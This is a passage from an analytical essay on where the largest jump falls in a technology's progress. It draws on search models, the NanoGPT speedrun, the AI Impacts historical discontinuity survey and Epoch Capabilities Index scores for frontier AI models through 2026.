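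Both models make a late largest jump likely if we measure jumps in absolute terms. In Kortum's model, which has a Pareto tail, jumps arrive at a steady pace and grow. In Jones's model with an exponential tail, jumps keep the same average size but arrive more and more often. The choice of model matters more for how large a jump to prepare for than for when to expect it. With an exponential tail, the largest of 10 jumps is on average 2.9 times the mean jump, and the largest of 1,000 is only 7.5 times the mean. With a Pareto tail, the largest jump grows roughly in proportion to the technology.

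The models also differ on when the largest percentage jump is likely to come. In Kortum's model, every jump is equally likely to be the largest, whereas in Jones's the largest is likely to come early, when the level is low. Both models fit a smooth exponential curve, so a forecaster can't choose between them from the smoothness of the curve alone.

A short list of jumps would not help much either. Ten jumps allow nine comparisons between neighbours, and the later jump should be larger in about 4.5 of them if the tail is exponential and about 5.5 if it is Pareto with index β = 2. Even if we knew the tail was Pareto, an estimate of 1/β from ten jumps would have a standard error of about 32%.

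### Is AI research a random search?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a good test because it documents every record. Jordan's *modded-nanogpt* describes the task, which is to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight specified chips as fast as possible. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

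Independent draws from a fixed pool cannot explain this. For the harmonic sum to reach 77, the contributors would have needed about 10³³ attempts. Even the 17 rises in the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4 would be expected only after about 37 million attempts. Speedrun contributors instead modify the current record, so a good attempt doesn't have to rediscover earlier improvements. If each modification had the same chance of helping, the number of records would grow in proportion to attempts. Yin and Wang found that the number of records on AI tasks grows faster than the logarithm of attempts but more slowly than in proportion to them, which puts most AI research between these extremes.

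Economists have long known that a fixed pool is a simplification. In Evenson and Kislev's *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976), applied research searches a given distribution, while basic research shifts it. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises Muth's model and its successors for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. It also describes Arthur and Polak's simulations of electronic logic, in which complex designs could be reached only after simpler ones existed. If discoveries keep opening new pools, and each pool has a ceiling, there may be a large jump near the start of each. The largest jump would then depend on which pool has the most room for improvement, and none of these models can predict when that pool will open.

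*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a similar pattern on a small scale. An AI agent ran about 100 successive experiments to improve an image-recognition model, keeping a change only if it beat the best result so far. One early idea produced roughly 80% of the total accuracy gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Dozens of experiments after that achieved very little, until the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and let it make broader changes to the code.

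The early jump fits well with Muth's model, in which the first improvement covers at least 80% of the distance to the ceiling one time in five. The recovery fits a shift to a larger pool. But this was a single run, and several things changed at once. Safdar and Saadeldin also attribute most of the agent's preference for small, safe changes to a rule that made it discard any change that didn't immediately improve the result. A more patient laboratory might find large jumps that such a rule excludes.

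### A few large innovations or many small ones

In the NanoGPT speedrun, each new record cut training time by about 4.4% on average. That saves about two minutes on a 45-minute run, but less than four seconds on a 1.43-minute run. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 improvements from one stretch of the competition, with estimated savings of half a second to four seconds each. The largest is about a seventh of the total.

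Many small ideas can still make one large jump. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach also examined the speedrun's second track, which uses a larger model. Most records there were modest too, but most of the total progress came in essentially one step, when contributors transferred the ideas that had already worked on the smaller model. A developer that saves up a year of minor improvements for its next release could produce a jump in the same way.

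Over a longer period, the gains look far more concentrated. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked why training a language model to a given level took so much less computation in 2023 than in 2012. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the results to the amount of computation that a typical notable model used in 2023. The estimated total was a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, made up as follows:

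| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs, the earlier standard design, with transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 | 12% |

Most innovations other than the transformer gave gains of less than a factor of 1.5. The transformer contributed more than all the others combined, so the distribution looks heavy-tailed. It dates from 2017, about the middle of the period.

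But the largest innovation did not necessarily produce the largest jump. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 8-fold or 29-fold in their small experiments, depending on the level of performance, and at roughly 77-fold for the training runs of 2017. Much of the 352-fold gain therefore came in the years after the invention, as researchers trained larger models. In the search models, by contrast, an idea's quality is fixed from the day someone finds it. A benchmark series would show the transformer's gains as many moderate jumps rather than one dramatic jump in 2017.

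The estimate is also fragile. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objected that an earlier version of the study involved "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" of computation. The study's experiments also didn't vary the training data, which may matter more than most of the algorithms.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale they tested, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better designs raised it 3.7-fold, or an average of 51% and 24% a year. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest innovation in the other study. The two results are compatible if one exceptional change preceded a long series of smaller ones, but a forecaster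 with data only from 2019 onwards would have little reason to suspect that such a large change was possible.

Such a change could also be hard to recognise when it arrives. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation whose benefits grow with scale may look modest in a small experiment, or even make performance worse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a related conclusion about automated research, using a simple model in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to exploit them. In this model, even a sudden leap in algorithm quality can raise capabilities only so far until developers accumulate more computing power. The size of the jump then depends on how much unused computing capacity they already have when the better algorithm appears.

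## Historical technologies: ships, altitude and the AI Impacts survey

Search models explain why successive jumps might grow or shrink, but they don't show how big the jumps in real technologies have been. The best collection of examples is the survey that Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts built up from 2015 onwards, which ranges from pyramids to superconductors. They wanted to know how likely AI is to advance by a sudden leap, since such a leap could shift power abruptly. In the survey, the largest jump in a series is often an early one when measured in years of progress, but it usually comes near the end when measured in metres, knots or tons.

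### Converting a jump into years

AI Impacts (2019) began with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed discontinuously. Many came from questions the researchers asked on Facebook and Quora or from a bounty they offered, and some came from searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. For each case they looked for a quantity with historical data, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day.

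For every new record, a researcher chose a curve to describe earlier progress, usually a straight line or an exponential, and started a new curve if the pace seemed to have changed. The rate of progress is the average rate between the first and last records on that curve. The size of the discontinuity is the time the new record would have taken at that rate, minus the time it took. Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 is 100 years of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

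For a straight line, this amounts to

*D* = *T* × *J*/*P* − *g*

where *J* is the jump, *P* is the total progress along the earlier trend, *T* is the number of years that progress took, and *g* is the time since the last record. The formula also works for an exponential trend if *J* and *P* are differences in logarithms. In both cases, a jump equal to all earlier progress is worth *T* years before we subtract *g*. The same achievement therefore counts for 2,000 years at the end of a 2,000-year trend, but for only two years at the end of a two-year trend.

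### What the survey found

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity *large* if it is at least 100 years, and *robust* if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. A discontinuity far ahead of a sparse or noisy trend can be large without being robust. In 38 trends, the researchers found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust, and 14 were both.

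Ten events produced those 14, because one event can affect several trends. They are the Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC), the steamship *Great Eastern* and the first transatlantic telegraph cable (both 1858), the second cable (1866), the Paris Gun (1918), the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), the George Washington Bridge (1931), nuclear weapons (1945), the intercontinental ballistic missile (1957) and the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ (1987).

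Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. But on average these discontinuities accounted for only 14% of a trend's total progress, even though the researchers had looked for trends with big jumps.

Nine of the ten events happened after 1800, which may partly reflect better records. Within the modern period, AI Impacts saw no obvious increase in their frequency. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust discontinuities of at least ten years, seven happened by 1960.

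### The *Great Eastern*

The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, had about six times the volume of any other ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, because no long data series exists for ships in general. This seems reasonable, since the largest ship in the world in 1855 was only slightly bigger than the largest of these warships.

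The warships' tonnage, a measure of cargo capacity, had grown from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. At that rate, reaching the *Great Eastern*'s 22,990 tons would have taken 419 years. It took three, so the discontinuity is 416 years.

However, the warships' growth rate had been rising, so a hyperbola fits their history better than an exponential does. On this curve, 1/tonnage³ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when ships would be infinitely large. Against this trend, no warship is more than ten years ahead, and the *Great Eastern* is only 11 years ahead in tonnage or 13 in displacement, as mentioned earlier.

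I don't think this makes the *Great Eastern* an ordinary ship. In 1858 the curve was only 11 years from infinity, so even an infinitely large ship would have been just 11 years ahead of it. The curve was also a bad forecast. No ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s length until 1899 or its gross tonnage until 1901. Anyone who fits a hyperbola to AI progress should expect the same problem, because no jump can be many years ahead of the curve when the curve is about to reach infinity.

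Nuño Sempere's independent study of the ship in *Discontinuous Progress* put the discontinuity in length at about 40 years, close to the 41 years that other ships took to overtake it. Catch-up time is a useful alternative to measuring a discontinuity in years of earlier progress, since it doesn't depend on which curve one fits to the past, but nobody can measure it until competitors have caught up.

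The ship also shows that a record jump can happen without a sudden improvement in what is worth building. It used iron and several other innovations, but Brunel built it so large mainly because he thought it was a good idea. Its cargo holds were never full, and it lost money for years.

### AlexNet and short histories

AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012, is often described as the start of modern AI. It mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every earlier competitor had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this jump was equivalent to only 3 years of progress when measured by the error rate, 4 years by its logarithm, or 6 years by its reciprocal.

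The competition had started in 2010, so the earlier trend was based on a single change, from a winning error rate of 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. At 2.4 percentage points a year, eliminating the remaining errors would have taken 10.75 years. AlexNet could not have reached the ten-year threshold on this measure, because even a perfect system in 2012 would have been only 9.75 years ahead of the trend.

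Most AI benchmarks have the same problem. If a benchmark has a two-year history of steady progress, a ten-year discontinuity requires a jump more than five times as large as all the progress so far. The survey's only other AI series, the rating of the best chess program, is much longer. It had no ten-year discontinuity between 1984 and 2018, and AI Impacts found its progress so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

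### Altitude

The greatest height reached by a man-made object is the clearest example of how the unit determines the answer. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) finds six discontinuities of more than ten years, using linear trends for the first four and exponential trends for the last two. The table also gives the result for the other type of curve, calculated from the same heights and starting dates.

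| Record | Rise over the previous record (m) | Length of earlier trend (years) | Discontinuity, linear trend (years) | Discontinuity, exponential trend (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon, 1784 | 1,300 | 1,984 | 1,032 | 300 |
| Balloon, 1803 | 3,280 | 1,984 | 1,693 | 377 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 25,341 | 130 | 227 | 61 |
| V-2 rocket, 1942 | 42,700 | 134 | 120 | 9 |
| V-2 rocket, 1944 | 89,600 | 29 | 36 | 11 |
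| Pellets, 1957 | 862,660,000 | 15 | about 10,200 | 35 |

The 1803 balloon rose to 7,280 metres, beating the previous record of 4,000 metres. The record had risen to that level from an estimated 200 metres in 200 BC, a gain of 3,800 metres in 1,984 years, or 1.915 metres a year. At that rate, the balloon's extra 3,280 metres would have taken 1,713 years. Subtracting the 20 years since the previous record leaves a discontinuity of 1,693 years, the largest in the series according to AI Impacts.

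In October 1957, the physicist Fritz Zwicky used a rocket and explosive charges to fire small metal pellets away from the Earth. The researchers estimate that the pellets were 864,000 kilometres away a day later, compared with the previous altitude record of 1,340 kilometres. In metres, this jump is more than 5,000 times as large as the other five combined. But rockets had been raising the record by about 20% a year since 1942, and at that rate the same 645-fold increase would take only 35 years.

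A slow early trend makes early jumps look enormous. Between 200 BC and 1784, altitude grew by about 0.15% a year on an exponential curve. At that rate, the pellets' 645-fold increase would have taken about 4,300 years. The early trend was slow mostly because few people were trying to send things high into the air, and its starting point is a guess. AI Impacts notes that if the early rate were ten times higher, the 1784 discontinuity would still be large, at about 100 years of progress instead of 1,000.

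The choice of curve matters just as much. If every trend is treated as exponential, the 1803 balloon remains the largest discontinuity, but at 377 years. If every trend is treated as linear, the pellets are the largest, at about 10,200 years. Dividing each discontinuity by the length of its own trend avoids some of this problem. Using the survey's figures, this gives 0.9 for the 1803 balloon, 1.7 for the Paris Gun and 2.3 for the pellets, so the largest jump is again the most recent.

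The size of a jump also depends on how often altitude is measured. Objects move continuously, so with fine enough measurement no altitude record is a jump. The researchers counted the pellets' first day of travel as one jump. If they had counted the whole journey to the far side of the Sun, which took about a year and a half, the discontinuity would have been 66 years. Pioneer 10 and Voyager 1 have since travelled much farther, so with one reading a year, the largest gains in metres come later still.

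### Other series in both units

The 1803 balloon's position also depends on the decision to leave out mountain climbers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) includes them, and the Incas had reached a summit of 6,739 metres by around 1500. The balloon went only 541 metres higher, and the paper does not calculate a discontinuity for it because nobody knows the earlier trend. The table below compares this series with others, including those from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* and *Historic trends in structure heights*.

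| Series | Largest in years of earlier progress | Largest in the original unit |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude reached by a person | Yuri Gagarin, 1961 (23 years) | Apollo 8, 1968 (376,000 km) |
| Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | Columbus's second voyage, 1493 (1,465 years) | R-7 missile, 1957 (about 9,700 knots) |
| Longest bridge span | Chakzam Bridge, 1430 (2,230 years) | Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge, 1998 (1,902 feet) |
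| Tallest freestanding structure ever built | Eiffel Tower, 1889 (about 10,000 years) | Burj Khalifa, 2009 (277 m) |
| Tallest building ever built | Singer Building, 1908 (383 years) | Burj Khalifa, 2010 (319 m) |
| Royal Navy warships, tonnage | *Warrior*, 1860 (77 years) | *Inflexible*, 1876 (2,303 tons) |
| Superconducting temperature, to 1993 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 (140 years) | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 (58 K) |

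In six of the seven series, the largest jump comes later when progress is measured in the original unit than when it is measured in years of progress. In the seventh, the same discovery is the largest jump by both measures. The gap between the two dates is over five centuries for bridges but only seven years for astronauts.

The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, can depend heavily on which earlier trend is used. The Eiffel Tower was 131 metres taller than the previous record. In AI Impacts' series of the tallest structures ever built, the earlier trend begins in 10,000 BC, and the tower represents about 10,000 years of progress. In its series of the tallest structures standing at the time, where the record dropped whenever a medieval spire collapsed, the earlier trend begins in 1874, and the tower represents 54 years. The choice of trend also affects the figures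 for bridges, but the Chakzam Bridge remained a discontinuity in every version the researchers tried.

The right-hand column can be roughly compared with the exchangeable baseline. The largest jump was the last of 24 in warship tonnage, the last of 19 in bridge spans and the last of 13 in building height. If jumps were exchangeable, the chances of this would be 1/24, 1/19 and 1/13. This looks like strong evidence that jumps in physical units grow over time, as one would expect if progress is roughly proportional to the level already reached. The bridges show no such tendency in percentage terms. The Chakzam Bridge was 90% longer than its predecessor, the George Washington Bridge 89% and the Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge 41%.

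But AI Impacts investigated these series because somebody suspected a large jump, and recent giants such as the Burj Khalifa come to mind easily. The largest jump therefore comes late more often in this sample than in technology generally. Sparse early data have the opposite effect when discontinuities are measured in years of progress. They can make early jumps look larger, because a missing record can turn several small steps into one large one. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be discontinuities of over a thousand years each, but the researchers think they may not know about earlier machines.

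### Where the jumps came from

Some of the largest discontinuities occurred when a technology that had been improving for years crossed a threshold. AI Impacts points out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes lacked the range, so they kept getting faster without affecting the transatlantic record. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, which put it 351 years ahead of the trend.

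The intercontinental missile is a more extreme example, because a ballistic missile must travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft to have made the crossing had averaged 288 knots. The first missiles able to cross were therefore bound to bring a huge jump in crossing speed, and someone who had been following rocket speeds could have predicted it. Scores on an AI benchmark that gives credit only for finishing a long project could jump in a similar way, even if the underlying skills improved steadily.

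Jumps were also much more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Measures closer to a technology's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker, had fewer. AI developers work hard to raise overall capability, which makes it more like cotton output than ship size, so I expect fewer jumps in a broad capability index than the survey's average suggests.

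Other discontinuities besides the Pyramid of Djoser also marked the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 K a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 K a year afterwards. If the pattern holds, a large jump is a reason to expect further large ones. AI Impacts calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything more than 20% taller until the Eiffel Tower, over four thousand years later.

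### How common are big discontinuities?

Because AI Impacts looked for suspected discontinuities, it describes the frequencies it found as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Sempere later tried to estimate a base rate from a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Its editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities in compiling it.

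After reading briefly about each technology, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24% of the sample, seemed big. Sempere guessed that a third of those would meet the survey's standard for large and robust, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with the survey's 32%. Eight of the 50 technologies provide a small check on that guess because the survey had already covered them. Sempere considered seven of the eight plausible big discontinuities, and the survey found discontinuities in three, all large and robust.

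Sempere estimated a yearly rate from how long each technology took to have its first big discontinuity, counting from 1750 or from the beginning of the technology if that was later. Excluding printing, whose discontinuity came before 1750, the waits were 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years. The average is 88 years, which gives a chance of roughly 1% a year, but only for technologies that have a big discontinuity at some point. For a technology chosen at random, Sempere multiplied this by a rounded 10% chance of a large, robust discontinuity to get about 0.1% a year.

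These waits don't suggest that big discontinuities come early in a technology's life. If the chance were the same every year, we would expect about three of the eleven to have arrived within 30 years, but only one did. A shortfall that large would happen by luck about one time in eight. The waits also measure only the time to the first big discontinuity, and a later one may have been larger.

For AI, Sempere raised the estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity, with a 2% chance of it arriving each year if there is one. The estimate came from a forecaster's intuition, prompted partly by the thought that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. Sempere added that the estimates might apply only while humans do the research.

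The Wikipedia sample was not chosen for suspected discontinuities, but it relies on one person's judgement instead of measurement. Sempere acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's assessments. However, the sample can include cases without good data. The survey, for example, does not count the printing press's effect on book prices as a large, robust discontinuity, which Sempere found hard to believe.

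### Continuous for whom?

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that such investigations are almost useless for thinking about AI risk, because nearly anything looks continuous to someone with enough archives, variables and hindsight. Coronavirus cases, for example, followed a smooth curve. Branwen thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for other groups and the way they made decisions. Large ships may have developed gradually for European shipbuilders but arrived suddenly for the Aztecs.

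Sempere replied that the objection didn't fit the Wikipedia sample. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last, and Sempere still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast. Radar also suddenly made German submarines much less effective. If hindsight does make jumps look smooth, 12 in 50 is a lower bound.

This answers the charge of explaining jumps away, but Branwen's other point still matters for anyone preparing for AI. A developer following its own experiments may see steady progress, while a government that learns of the results only at release sees a jump. The government needs a safety margin for that jump, which may be much larger than any in the developer's data.

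People discussing Sempere's estimates disagreed about GPT-3 for a related reason. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about ten times as many as the largest previous language model, which Microsoft had introduced a few months earlier. But its errors in predicting text followed the same curve as those of smaller models. One commenter considered this a typical case of continuous progress, while another replied that GPT-3 could still have been a discontinuity in reasoning or writing code.

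They also discussed whether a secret government project could cause a discontinuity by spending 10,000 times as much as existing AI projects, about $1 trillion instead of $100 million. One commenter estimated that this would amount to slightly under four years of progress, well short of the survey's ten-year threshold, because the computation used in the largest AI training runs had been growing so fast.

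## The Epoch Capabilities Index from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2

Most AI benchmarks, like the competition that AlexNet won, have too short a history to be much use for studying the largest jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Its scores for leading models run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the end of 2026, which is long enough to locate the largest jump and to see how easily its position changes.

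### How Epoch fits the index

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has an unknown capability *C*, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty *D* and slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 scores 12%, a model at 160 scores 88%, and a model at 170 scores 98%. Another ten points of capability would add less than two percentage points, so this benchmark can hardly separate the best models, and a harder one is needed to compare them.

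Few models have been tested on every benchmark. The original dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method works because different benchmarks have some models in common. If an old model and a newer one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the newer one and the latest were both tested on a hard one, the old model and the latest can be placed on the same scale even though they have no benchmark in common. A least-squares program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once, with a small penalty on extreme values. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an index score.

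The formula uses capability and difficulty only through their difference, *C* − *D*, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty does not change its result. Neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero or unit. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

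Differences between scores on the index are meaningful but ratios are not, so it would be meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and the index has no maximum score that would compress later gains. But equal gains on the index need not match equal gains on other measures. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain was associated with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete.

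The formula also treats capability as a single number, although models are better at some tasks than others. The fit underestimates Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a software benchmark and Gemini models at working out where a photograph was taken. Whether a release counts as a jump can therefore depend on which tasks are measured. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model took the overall lead with 166 and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. It scored 164 on the software engineering version, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1, so that version alone would have shown no jump.

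### Why old scores move

Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it. New benchmarks are especially likely to cause this, because nearly every model does badly on them at first, and scores near zero give little information about a benchmark's difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the fit overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. Once a strong model does well on one, its estimated difficulty changes, and so do the capability scores of the other models tested on it.

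The choice of unit also affects scores. If new results shrink the estimated distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 10%, every point becomes 10% smaller. A model that was 20 points above GPT-5 then rises from 170 to 172, although the model itself has not changed.

A model's score on the index can change over time. For the four models below, scores moved by one to three points and the gaps between models by about one. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported Epoch's scores as 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By 1 September they were 162.48 and 161.71. By 23 October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the latest scores in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra had risen from 166 to 169 and Claude Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166.

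GPT-4's score moved further, from 126.19 in September to 122 in November on Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a public dashboard that uses Epoch's data. A smaller unit can't fully explain the change, because it would have had to double the distance between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same stretching would have raised Claude Fable 5 to about 176, above its much newer successor. The refit must therefore have changed the estimate for GPT-4 itself. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch has also changed its statistical method, which may account for part of the fall.

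Subtracting scores from different versions can therefore produce a spurious jump of several points. Each calculation below uses scores from a single version unless otherwise noted.

### The frontier series

Epoch AI fitted separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models, using the index as of 1 September 2026, and published the scores. The table combines the two groups and includes only models that scored higher than every earlier model.

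| Release | Model | Score | 90% interval | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.19 | 120.78–130.06 | – |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.51 | 122.14–128.87 | 0.32 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.61 | 123.00–128.84 | 1.10 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.80 | 124.17–130.67 | 1.19 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | fixed | 1.20 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 132.97–138.02 | **6.64** |
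| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 | 6.03 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 142.62–147.29 | 1.96 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 | 2.43 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 145.97–151.30 | 0.45 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | fixed | 2.49 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 148.88–152.47 | 0.29 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 151.28–155.05 | 2.77 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 153.04–157.24 | 2.01 |
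| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 153.70–159.65 | 1.15 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 156.10–161.24 | 2.33 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 | 3.16 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 | 0.77 |

The earlier examples used these 17 jumps. The jumps end with Claude Fable 5 in June, so they don't include the records set between then and Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

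The largest jump is the fifth, by o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The next jump, by the larger model o1, was almost as big, and all the others were less than half the size of o1-mini's. The largest jump came early in the sequence of jumps but near the middle of the period by date, 18 months into 39. If every order of the jumps were equally likely, the largest would have had a 29% chance of being among the first five.

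There are five record jumps, compared with 3.4 expected under exchangeability. A random order of 17 jumps produces five or more about 21% of the time, so this is little evidence of a trend. The count is also sensitive to small changes. All five record jumps come at the beginning, and three of them, at 1.10, 1.19 and 1.20 points, are far too close together for the index to tell apart. Reversing the order of those three would leave three record jumps. If a model had to beat the old record by at least one point to count, there would be 13 jumps and only two would set records, compared with 3.2 expected.

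The sizes don't look heavy-tailed either. The average jump is 2.1 points, and o1-mini's is 3.1 times that. If sizes followed an exponential distribution, the largest of 17 would on average be 3.4 times the mean. If they do follow one and have no trend, each future jump has a 4% to 5% chance of exceeding o1-mini's, and there is an even chance that at least one of the next 15 will. There were nine jumps in the year to mid-March 2026, and at that rate 15 would take about 20 months.

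The jumps look much less dramatic when gains are counted by year. In the first year after GPT-4, the best score rose by only 0.3 points. It rose by 16.2 points in the second year, which includes o1-mini and o1, and by 15.9 in the third. The third year's largest single jump was only 2.8 points, but it had nine jumps instead of five, as one would expect if faster releases divide progress into smaller gains.

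Someone who used only one company's models would have seen different jumps. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the frontier by only 1.96 points, but it scored 8.44 points above Google's previous best model. o1-mini scored 7.59 points above OpenAI's previous best, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.51 points above Anthropic's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet isn't in the table because o1 had already scored slightly higher.

### Changing the start, the end and the version

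Epoch's September data begin in February 2023 with Meta's LLaMA models. Starting the series there adds a first jump of 16.48 points, from LLaMA-65B at 109.71 to GPT-4 at 126.19. That is two and a half times as large as o1-mini's jump. But LLaMA-65B was never the best model in the world. Epoch regards GPT-4 as the first genuine frontier model in these data because the standard index excludes models released before 2023.

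An older version of the index, with data up to December 2025, fills some of the gap. Epoch AI relaxed its rules for that version to admit models from December 2021 onwards, including some with results on only three benchmarks. GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scored 118.62, almost ten points above LLaMA-65B. With GPT-3.5 included, GPT-4's jump shrinks to 7.18, and GPT-3.5's jump of 8.65 becomes the largest. That figure is very uncertain, because the 90% interval for GPT-3.5's score runs from 104 to 122, and the interval for the previous record holder, Megatron-Turing, runs from 94 to 127.

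The older version also differs after GPT-4. It lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.32 in May 2024, between GPT-4o and o1-mini, which makes o1-mini's jump smaller. The September 2026 data contain two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one from May 2024 with a score of 127.17 and one from September 2024 with 132.69. The older table apparently paired the September version's score with the May date.

| Data and choice | Largest jump | Position |
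|---|---|---|
| September 2026, from GPT-4 | o1-mini, 6.64 | 5th of 17 |
| September 2026, from LLaMA-65B | GPT-4, 16.48 | 1st of 18 |
| September 2026, from GPT-4, with o1-preview counted before o1-mini | o1, 6.03 | 7th of 18 |
| December 2025, from 2021 | GPT-3.5, 8.65 | 3rd of 16 |
| December 2025, from GPT-4 | o1, 5.85 | 6th of 12 |
| December 2025, from GPT-4, with Gemini 1.5 Pro moved to September 2024 | o1-mini, 6.43 | 5th of 12 |

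The third row concerns o1-preview, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-mini and which scored 135.77. Treating it as a separate step splits the jump into 5.77 and 0.87 points, which makes o1's jump the largest even though no scores have changed.

The original fit in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* divided the gain between the two models quite differently. Its results, converted to index points, put o1-mini 8.3 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 only 2.9 above o1-mini. The combined gain was 11 to 13 points in all three versions, so the index is much better at measuring how far the two releases together moved the frontier than at dividing the gain between them.

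Globaia's November 2026 figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is 174. That is 8 points above the 166 that GPT-6 Astra scored when it first took the lead, which would make it the largest jump since GPT-4. It is only 5 points above the 169 that Epoch gave both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 23 October, which would make it the third largest. Neither comparison is reliable, because GPT-4's score has fallen to 122, which means that the November scores come from a different version of the index from September's, and perhaps from October's as well.

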